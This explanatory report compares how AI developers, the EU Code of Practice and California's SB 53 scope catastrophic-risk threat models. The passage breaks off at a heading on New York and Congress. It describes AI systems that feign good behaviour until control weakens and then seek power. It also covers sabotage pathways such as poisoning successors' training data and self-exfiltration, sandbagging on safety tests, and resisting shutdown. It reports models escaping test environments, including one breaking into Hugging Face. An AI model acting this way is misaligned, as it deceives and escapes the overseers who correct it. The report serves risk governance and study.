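# The Scope of Catastrophic-Risk Threat Models in Frontier AI Development

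## What a threat model is and what its scope includes

A threat model describes who or what could cause a specific harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, write threat models for the worst outcomes their systems might contribute to, such as a deliberate pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. These threat models shape what a company tests for, which safeguards it builds, and when it holds a model back. Many of them appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they find, measure, and limit the most severe risks of these models. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. By June 2025, more than a dozen firms had their own, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*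 (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong.

The scope of a threat model is the set of pathways, actors, drivers and time spans it considers. Every threat model leaves something out. A developer can consider only what its own models might do, or it can also include rival developers, wars and environmental change. A wider scope can reveal a neglected danger, but the analysis takes more effort and usually rests on weaker evidence.

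### From computer security to frontier AI

Developers took threat modeling from computer security and national security. A security engineer protecting a hospital's patient records lists who might want them, what those people can do, and how they could get into the system. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar process for AI, in which analysts anticipate how various "threat actors" could use frontier AI to cause harm and map the routes from the model to the outcome. They can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might enable it, or start from what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two, with help from forecasts, expert surveys and tabletop exercises.

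That description, inherited from security, centres on a hostile person, but some of the dangers that developers now model involve no such person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes in its threat model for sabotage both AI systems that pursue dangerous goals of their own and AI systems that simply make a mistake when the stakes are high. A definition that fits current practice therefore has to include sources of danger other than people.

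Researchers who study the loss of human control over AI use the term even more loosely. The discussion site LessWrong defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the idea that a threat model should ideally have two parts. The first is a development model, which describes how we get artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The second is a risk model, which describes how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe.

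*Threat Model Literature Review* divides Ajeya Cotra's account of an AI takeover into a development model and a risk model. The development model assumes that companies race to train powerful models, that a training method based on human feedback scales far enough to automate science, and that companies take only the obvious precautions. In the risk model, an AI system trained this way learns to plan, comes to understand its own situation, behaves well while people can still correct it, and seeks power once their control weakens. The review faults Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for having no development model, since the report does not explain how the dangerous systems come to exist.

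The development model affects the choice of scope more than it may seem to. Cotra's account assumes that companies are racing, so anyone who fills in both parts this way includes a condition that no single company controls. A company assessing a model it has already built can skip the development model. Its threat model then starts from the finished system and leaves out whatever pushed the company to build that system so fast.

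### Pathways, drivers and catastrophe

A pathway is a chain of causes leading from an AI system or its development to a catastrophic outcome. One threat model can contain several pathways. Anthropic divides sabotage into eight pathways, including ones in which an AI system poisons the training data of its successors, copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, or distorts decisions inside a major government.

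A driver is a condition that makes a pathway more or less likely without being a step in it, such as an arms race or a food crisis. The British government makes a similar distinction between acute risks, which may need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which wear down a society over a longer period. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives the example of antibiotic resistance. Resistance does not start a pandemic, but if antibiotics no longer work when one arrives, more people could die from secondary bacterial infections. A condition that raises the death toll also counts as a driver, because whether an outbreak becomes a catastrophe depends partly on how many people it kills.

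The UK government dropped chronic risks from its main national risk assessment in 2022 and later studied 26 of them separately in *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), including geopolitical and environmental risks. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials responsible for an acute risk must now also show how chronic risks, such as AI and climate change, make it worse, so the main assessment still takes these drivers into account.

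"Catastrophic risk" has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "severe harm" and defines it with numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning and gives no number. The UK register, which ranks dangers to the whole country, reserves "catastrophic" for the top of a five-point impact scale.

| | Harm to people | Economic damage | What the bar does |
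|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Helps decide whether the company tracks a risk at all |
| Anthropic | No number: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No number | Describes the kind of risk the policy is for |
| UK register, 2025 edition, as cited by the Frontier Model Forum | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Gives the top impact score to a risk already on the register |

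An attack that killed 1,500 people and injured few others would reach the top of the British scale. Whether it met OpenAI's bar would depend on how one reads "thousands", and it would hardly destabilise global systems. The British figure also has a different job. The register contains many risks with lower scores, so a danger that misses the 1,000 mark stays on the list, whereas a danger that misses OpenAI's bar fails one of the company's criteria for full tracking. (For legal compliance OpenAI works with a much lower figure, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, which it gives in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.)

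Anthropic's wording makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a given event would count, but it allows for harms other than deaths. For example, one of the company's threat models concerns AI that speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power within and between nations, which could happen without any deaths.

### The dimensions of scope

A threat model can be wide in one respect and narrow in another. Its scope depends on the minimum severity of the outcomes it covers, the kinds of harm it includes, and which actors it considers. Anthropic's policy considers actors ranging from people with an undergraduate science degree to teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. For the most capable future systems, it adds the company's own staff, including the chief executive.

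A threat model's scope also includes a time span, which is easy to overlook. The UK government estimates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats change more quickly. A factor that acts over decades, such as climate change, will barely affect a two-year estimate, however important it is in the long run.

Causal distance is the number of steps between the AI system and the harm. Sabotage of safety research is a distant cause, since the act itself injures no one but raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that would raise those odds by, for example, half or more. Companies therefore already model some distant causes, at least where the causal chain begins with their own systems.

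The last dimension is the system boundary, which separates what an analysis models from what it takes as given. An analyst can draw it around the model, the company, the industry or the world. This choice is separate from the choice of distance. Anthropic's sabotage analysis, for example, combines a long causal chain with a boundary drawn mostly around one company.

### Modelling, monitoring and preventing

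Arguments about scope often fail to distinguish what a developer should model, what it should monitor and what it must prevent, though the answers can differ for the same danger. OpenAI fully tracks three areas of capability and keeps a second list of "Research Categories", which includes nuclear and radiological weapons. It develops threat models and tests for this second list without applying the full set of obligations. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats threat modelling as separate from the search for emerging risks, which can involve studying how people use models after release.

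Anthropic's threat models include dangers that the company does not believe it can prevent by itself. Its policy sets out both the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic intends to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do, but it declines to commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that the overall risk depends on many developers.

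A company's inability to stop a war is a poor reason to leave war out of its threat models, because a war might change which safeguards the company needs. Including war does not oblige the company to prevent wars or even to monitor for them, since it could use someone else's forecasts.

### One pandemic at four boundaries

Suppose a small group with some scientific training asks an AI model to help it start a pandemic with a known pathogen. The expected number of deaths is roughly the number of such attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of deaths per success. A threat model covers different parts of this product depending on its system boundary.

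When a threat model covers only the AI model itself, the analyst asks whether the model can help someone cause harm. Anthropic tested this with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, by giving participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from the control group, which could use the internet, scored 25% on average. Plans from participants who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set for its stronger tier of protection, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic applied the stronger tier anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for it.

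Such a trial produces a score that can be compared across models. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4, for example, raised scores by a factor of 1.70. But the trial measures only written plans, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to infer from them how a real project lasting months would go. Nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much depends on practical skill that can't be learned from text.

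Extending a threat model's scope from the model to the company adds the question of whether the safeguards hold. The model's ability to help matters less if filters block the answer, and more if someone can get around the filters or steal the model. Anthropic's report covers both possibilities, along with the customers whom the company exempts from the filters, including one life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No test of the model's abilities would have revealed that, but an assessment of the company's safeguards could. This wider assessment is harder for outsiders to check because the evidence consists of internal records. Anthropic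 withholds some of them for reasons of public safety, so outsiders have to take the company's word or rely on a reviewer with access.

When a threat model covers the whole industry, the analyst asks what happens after a refusal. If a rival's model is weaker but still good enough, and has poorer safeguards, the group can use it instead, and the first company's precautions have reduced the risk less than they appeared to. Anthropic gives a related warning that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

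Anthropic estimates both the marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from everyone else's, and the risk that would exist if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. The second estimate does not fully capture the risk in this example because it leaves out the careless rival. To estimate the real industry's risk, a company would need to know how well its competitors' safeguards work, and it has no right to inspect them. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of "risk creep", in which a developer that measures itself against a worsening field can gradually let its own standards slip.

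The broadest threat models include conditions in the world that affect how many attacks are attempted and how many people die in each successful one. A war might lead more groups to attempt a biological attack. Weak health systems might let an outbreak spread further and kill more of the people it infected. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the chance of success, war doubles the number of attempts, and failing hospitals double the deaths from each successful attack. Expected deaths then rise eightfold, but a test of the AI model detects only the doubled chance of success. A broad threat model also includes remedies unrelated to the AI model. For example, OpenAI lists contributing to pandemic preparedness among its responses if a model reaches its highest threshold for biological risk.

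Precision is the main thing the analyst gives up at this boundary, because no experiment on an AI model measures how many people a war will radicalise. Official estimates help only in part. The UK government puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 5 to 25% over five years, but the figure does not isolate the share due to AI. Anthropic treats that share as a separate question, which depends on how much the AI system helped and what the attackers would have done without it.

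The extra work may also leave the company's decisions unchanged. In the invented figures, war and failing hospitals multiply the value of every safeguard by four, which strengthens the case for spending on safeguards but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking changes if war alters the kind of attacker as well as the number, for instance by giving trained specialists or a state's money to groups that had neither. Safeguards designed to stop novices would then be used against attackers they weren't designed for.

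## How developers decide which risks to track

A developer must decide whether to track a risk before it decides how far to trace the risk's effects outside the company. Some developers have published the criteria they use, which together form an inclusion test. A risk that passes can affect whether a model is released. OpenAI, for example, evaluates models for each risk on its main list before major releases and commits to withholding a model until the safeguards are ready. A risk that fails the test may still be covered by a company's usage rules or ordinary research, but the company's risk framework doesn't require anyone to withhold a model because of it.

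### The published tests

The Frontier Model Forum describes four features of the risks for which frameworks are most useful. OpenAI has five criteria, and Anthropic sets out its own in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report. The table matches them by subject, with the official names in italics.

| Subject | Frontier Model Forum (June 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
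|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | *Severity and scale*: severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | *Severe*: a plausible threat model leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High potential damage combined with high likelihood |
| Route to the harm | *Credibility*: a credible pathway, even if it is an unlikely one | *Plausible*: an identifiable causal pathway that frontier AI enables | The scenario survives a check against historical analogies |
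| What AI adds | *Heightened marginal risk*: more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools | *Net new*: impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with, for example, the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI | A clear role for AI beyond other technologies and background conditions |
| Time to react | *Velocity and irreversibility*: instantaneous or potentially irreversible | *Instantaneous or irremediable*: felt immediately, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | More weight on prevention if early warning is hard to get |
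| Testing | No such feature | *Measurable*: capability tests closely track the potential for the harm | No such criterion |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, shortly before OpenAI's test, tracks an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria drew partly on Meta's, and its main addition is measurability. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, writes a threat scenario for it, and then lists the capabilities an AI model would need to bring it about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which the outcome is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows the best security practice.

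OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and mandatory safeguards, only if it meets all five of the company's criteria. Anthropic ranks threats instead. It sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of ten thousand, since both come to a thousand expected deaths. OpenAI's criteria don't allow this trade-off, because they require a traceable route to the harm but no estimate of its likelihood. Anthropic also gives a threat higher priority if work on it would prepare the company for other threats, which is one reason it prioritizes sabotage by AI models.

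Whether AI adds to a risk depends on the baseline a developer uses. OpenAI compares a danger with what people could do without frontier AI, so a rival's new model does not count as an existing tool and its release cannot remove a risk from OpenAI's list. Anthropic excludes the effects of "other technologies and background conditions". A war or a food crisis is a background condition, so Anthropic rules out most drivers of catastrophe before it considers what AI contributes.

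OpenAI can still place a risk that doesn't meet its criteria for tracking on a second list, the Research Categories. Some capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, are on this list because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against tracked risks. One example is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautiously high estimate of the model's real capabilities.

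Google builds its framework around thresholds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels in certain domains so that Google can spot less extreme risks sooner. These levels lower the severity at which Google starts tracking risks in domains it has already chosen, whereas OpenAI's second list widens the range of domains that get some attention.

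OpenAI's criteria may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for cyber capability, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Anthropic revises its rules more often. According to the company, its Responsible Scaling Policy is now at version 3.4, which has been in effect since July 2026.

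### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

OpenAI's original framework treated persuasion as a tracked risk. The most severe level described content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action". The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category.

OpenAI left persuasion out of the risks it tracks because it believes that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and because it judged that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria for inclusion. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company still addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as well as through investigations into influence operations and limits on political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI also backs state laws on content provenance, which would help people tell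 where a picture or text came from.

Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety and security experts. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of the persuasion problem but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". Mowshowitz also cited an assessment by OpenAI's o3 model that described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a Research Category.

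A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the recommendation points to a gap in OpenAI's reasoning. Failing the five criteria explains why persuasion is not a Tracked Category, but not why it is missing from the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". The argument about societal solutions is similarly weak because it concerns who can fix the problem. OpenAI tracks biological weapons even though pandemics also need a societal response.

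OpenAI does not specify which criterion persuasion fails. It is probably severity, which the company defines by deaths, injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election might cause none of these directly, and the harm might emerge slowly enough to fail the fifth criterion as well. The current framework still partly covers persuasion, because its Research Category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information.

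Google added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list. Flynn and colleagues set the threshold at models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale". The threshold builds on Google's research into how AI systems manipulate people and how to test for it. Google's decision makes it harder to argue that a developer cannot define a threshold for manipulation, though it doesn't prove that the danger is severe.

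OpenAI has since written a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet specific regulatory obligations. That framework sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation, although its Preparedness Framework still leaves it out.

OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list in April 2025, and it explained this decision more fully. Building a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and the company cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting. It moved both kinds of weapon to the Research Categories and decided to concentrate on nuclear ones because they would probably do much more harm. The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is lower, but the secrecy only limits what OpenAI can measure. Requiring risks to be measurable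 can therefore take a severe danger off the main list.

### Cyberattack

OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not count them among its priority threats. Anthropic's February 2026 report covers sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, which it divides into known and novel types. The August 2026 edition renames sabotage "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and still omits cyberattacks.

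Anthropic justifies its short list by arguing that focusing on a few risks produces more robust safeguards, some of which also help against other risks. It leaves cyberattacks to its Threat Intelligence researchers, who monitor how people use its models in attacks so that the company can develop defences. Its criteria may also explain why cyberattacks are not on the list. The historical check lowers the priority of attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging in the past, and cyberattacks, though common, have killed far fewer people than pandemics.

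In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, Mowshowitz called the exclusion of cyberattacks "odd, even now". He understood the argument that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought that a developer has to deal with it in practice.

Anthropic already does so in some respects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, describes how the company held a model back from general release until better safeguards were ready and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It also cites Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. An attack counts only if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement on tests that Anthropic considers high-risk, including tests of cyber-offence.

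For each priority threat, Anthropic's Risk Report explains how the harm could occur, describes the safeguards and assesses the overall risk. It gives no comparable assessment of cyberattack, even though that threat has affected when Anthropic releases its models. The company evidently takes cyberattack seriously, so the omission matters mostly to outsiders.

The historical argument has also weakened. Anthropic's check makes an exception where there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the historical pattern. Biological weapons need that exception too, because deadly attacks by small groups have been rare. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such attacks used to require scarce experts. If AI removes that limit,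 the record of past cyberattacks is a poor guide to future ones. Showing that future attacks could be as bad as a pandemic would still require a further argument.

OpenAI's experience shows, however, that a company can track a risk and still miss an instance of it. OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get past monitoring and sandboxing (isolation from outside systems). Yet it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. The system checks every token, a small unit of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

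### How an outside evaluation graded the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published an evaluation of twelve frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

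Risk identification was one of four equally weighted parts of the assessment and covered how well a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and models how a risk turns into harm. The median score was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, Meta with 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI with 22% each. G42 scored 17%, NVIDIA 14%, Magic 12% and Amazon 11%, while Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 7% each. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

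On individual criteria, OpenAI got 63% for its coverage of known risks, partly because it splits autonomy into several subcategories. Google DeepMind, the only company to cover all four domains that the evaluators suggested, got 43%. Meta scored highest on modelling how harm comes about, with 41% for its published scenarios. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none scored above 10% for seeking out unknown kinds of risk.

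Most companies also did badly at explaining what they leave out, with only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scoring above 10%. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria but fault them for not showing why the excluded categories fail those criteria. Cohere, despite its low total score, states that it rejects nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because it considers the studies of their likelihood methodologically immature.

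The evaluators scored only the frameworks, so a company with careful private procedures but a brief policy would score badly, and one that breaks detailed promises could score well. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the evaluators disclose. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy and doesn't cover the criteria in the 2026 Risk Report. The finding about exclusions is still easy to check against OpenAI's text, which excludes persuasion without naming the criterion that persuasion fails.

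### Six cases against the criteria

The criteria give different results for some dangers. The verdicts in the table are an interpretation, and the companies might dispute some of them. Where a criterion excludes a danger or ranks it low, the entry lists that criterion.

| Case | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon | In | In | In |
| A cyberattack shuts down a power grid | In | In, if the damage is large enough to be *severe* | Low rank: historical check |
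| Automated research upsets the balance of power | In, through the capability | Capability in, but this outcome out: *severe* and *measurable* | In |
| AI speeds up a nuclear crisis | Out: *heightened marginal risk* | Out: *measurable*, perhaps *net new* | Out: clear role for AI |
| People gradually lose influence to AI systems | Doubtful: *velocity and irreversibility* | Out: *measurable*, probably *severe* | Low rank: early warning |
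| Climate change destabilises states | Out: *heightened marginal risk* | Out: *net new* | Out: clear role for AI |

Meta's criteria should give the same results as OpenAI's wherever measurability is not the obstacle.

A novice making a biological weapon best fits the criteria for tracking a risk. A state laboratory could have made such a weapon in 2021, but a novice could not, so the outcome is net new for the novice. Developers can measure how much a model helps, and nobody can reverse an outbreak once it spreads.

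The attack on the power grid is less straightforward. Skilled state hackers could already attack a grid in 2021, so the outcome is net new only if AI lets weaker groups do it or makes such attacks much cheaper or larger. A blackout of a few hours would fall well short of OpenAI's severity threshold, but one lasting weeks across a large region might meet it.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because it could create new dangers faster than the company can find and control them. Anthropic shares that worry but also counts the shift in power that automated research could cause, which could happen even if people stay in control of the AI and without the deaths or damage that OpenAI's threshold requires. A test can show how much a model speeds up research, but not which government or company will gain from it. OpenAI would therefore notice the capability without having assessed how it could shift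 power.

In the nuclear crisis case, two governments would rely on AI to interpret warnings and propose responses, leaving each less time to think before the other acts. The potential harm is enormous and immediate. But no test of a single model can measure how two governments will behave in a crisis, and OpenAI's nuclear Research Category concerns access to weapons. The net-new criterion applies to an outcome "as described", so its answer depends on the description. Nuclear war was possible long before frontier AI, which would rule the case out, but a war that starts because AI has shortened the time for decisions would be new almost by definition. Anthropic's criterion is less sensitive to wording, but AI's share of the risk is hard to separate from that of the existing weapons and rivalry.

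The gradual loss of human influence fails to qualify for other reasons. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, over decades, until people could no longer take them back. OpenAI's fifth criterion does not exclude this, because a slow harm can qualify if it is irremediable. The obstacle is measurement, because people give up authority through many separate decisions and no test of a model shows how much they have given up. Under Anthropic's criteria, a slow process ranks lower because it allows more time for warnings and responses. That reasoning holds only if people notice the change while they can still reverse it.

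Climate-driven instability fails every test because drought and failed harvests can destabilise a state without any help from AI, so it doesn't belong on an AI developer's list as a separate entry. But the tests sort capabilities and threats, whereas climate change is a driver that can make threats more likely. A developer can leave it off the list and still include unstable states in its threat model for biological weapons, if it thinks instability would lead more groups to attempt an attack. Anthropic's first criterion arguably requires this kind of analysis, because it depends on how likely the damage is, and estimating that requires an assumption about how many people will try.

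## What laws and public standards require developers to consider

The law may require a developer to assess a risk that it left off its own list. The main legal texts for frontier AI are the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The European rules name four risks and require developers to search for others. SB 53 has a single definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes most slow or diffuse harm.

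### The EU Code's fixed list and open search

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that the European Commission published in July 2025, or by showing compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with scope. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

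Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

No inclusion test applies to these four. A signatory therefore has to assess manipulation and nuclear weapons whatever its own criteria say about them.

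The Code also requires signatories to list further risks that could stem from their models, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include concentration of power and harm to the environment, economic security and democratic processes. They must also consider past incidents, near misses and what is known about similar models.

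A risk on this list counts as systemic if it has three features: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on or use the model. Speed, irreversibility and a tendency to trigger other risks strengthen the case, but the Code doesn't require them. A slow, reversible harm can therefore qualify, although OpenAI's fifth criterion would exclude it.

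The search is less demanding than the list of examples suggests, because each company conducts its own search and judges the results. Two signatories could follow the process in good faith and produce different lists, and one might conclude that no risks qualify beyond the four compulsory ones.

War and drought don't stem from a model, so they don't belong on the list as separate risks, but they can affect the analysis of risks that do stem from one. The Code's potential sources of systemic risk include the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment, and interactions with other AI systems. A signatory can therefore trace a model's risks to causes outside the model, though the Code doesn't specify how far.

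### Scenarios and risk modelling

For each risk it identifies, a signatory must develop scenarios in which the risk materialises. The Code requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". The signatory then models the risk by specifying the pathways from the model to the harm. This is threat modelling, but the Code calls it "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

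The signatory must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either as a number or as a rating such as "moderate". This goes beyond the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues evaluated, none of which published such scores. The estimates may not become public under the Code, however, because only the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, receives the full framework. The public gets a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

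Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. For the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A risk that is hard to measure therefore stays in the analysis, whereas OpenAI's test can exclude it. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

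### Where European enforcement stands

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

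In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, models from both companies had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

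Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, the Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question Euronews raised in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. The Act exempts research activities, and both sets of breaches happened during tests. Stanciuc reports the counterargument that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

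The Code helps the Commission because signatories accept that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, a company could satisfy European law with a threat model that begins at release and omits what the model might do inside the company before then.

Enforcement also depends on what companies disclose. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to develop the capacity to verify them.

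### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

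- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, including many military uses.

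The numerical threshold is far below OpenAI's thousands of deaths, but the "single incident" wording narrows the definition again. Suppose a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, and that person kills ten people in each of twelve separate attacks over a year. The total of 120 deaths is more than twice the legal figure, yet no single attack reaches it. The same problem arises if an unsupervised model steals $20 million from each of a hundred companies in unrelated frauds. The losses total $2 billion, but no single theft exceeds $1 billion.

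An earlier draft would probably have covered both cases. It set a higher threshold of more than 100 people but applied to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The state could still argue that twelve linked attacks are one incident, but the removal of the broader wording would count against that argument.

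Harm with several causes can qualify if the causes combine in a single event. If a model acting on its own disables hospital computers during a heatwave and 60 patients die, the deaths can qualify even though the heat contributed, because the law requires only that the model's contribution be material. Harm spread across an industry is harder to fit into the definition. If ten developers' models were each responsible for $200 million in separate thefts, no developer would come near the threshold.

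Deleting "single incident" would still leave out the slowest harms, because the list of causes does not cover them. If a government gradually hands its decisions to AI systems, no one has built a weapon or committed a crime, and the systems have not evaded anyone's control. The list also excludes some sudden disasters. If a hacker directs a model at every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside the cyberattack clause no matter how many people die, because the model acted with meaningful human oversight.

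California may turn out to be stricter than Europe about what happens before a model is released. SB 53 expressly covers the development and internal use of models, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The review does not have to include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law provides no regular way to reconsider which dangers it covers.

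### New York and Congress

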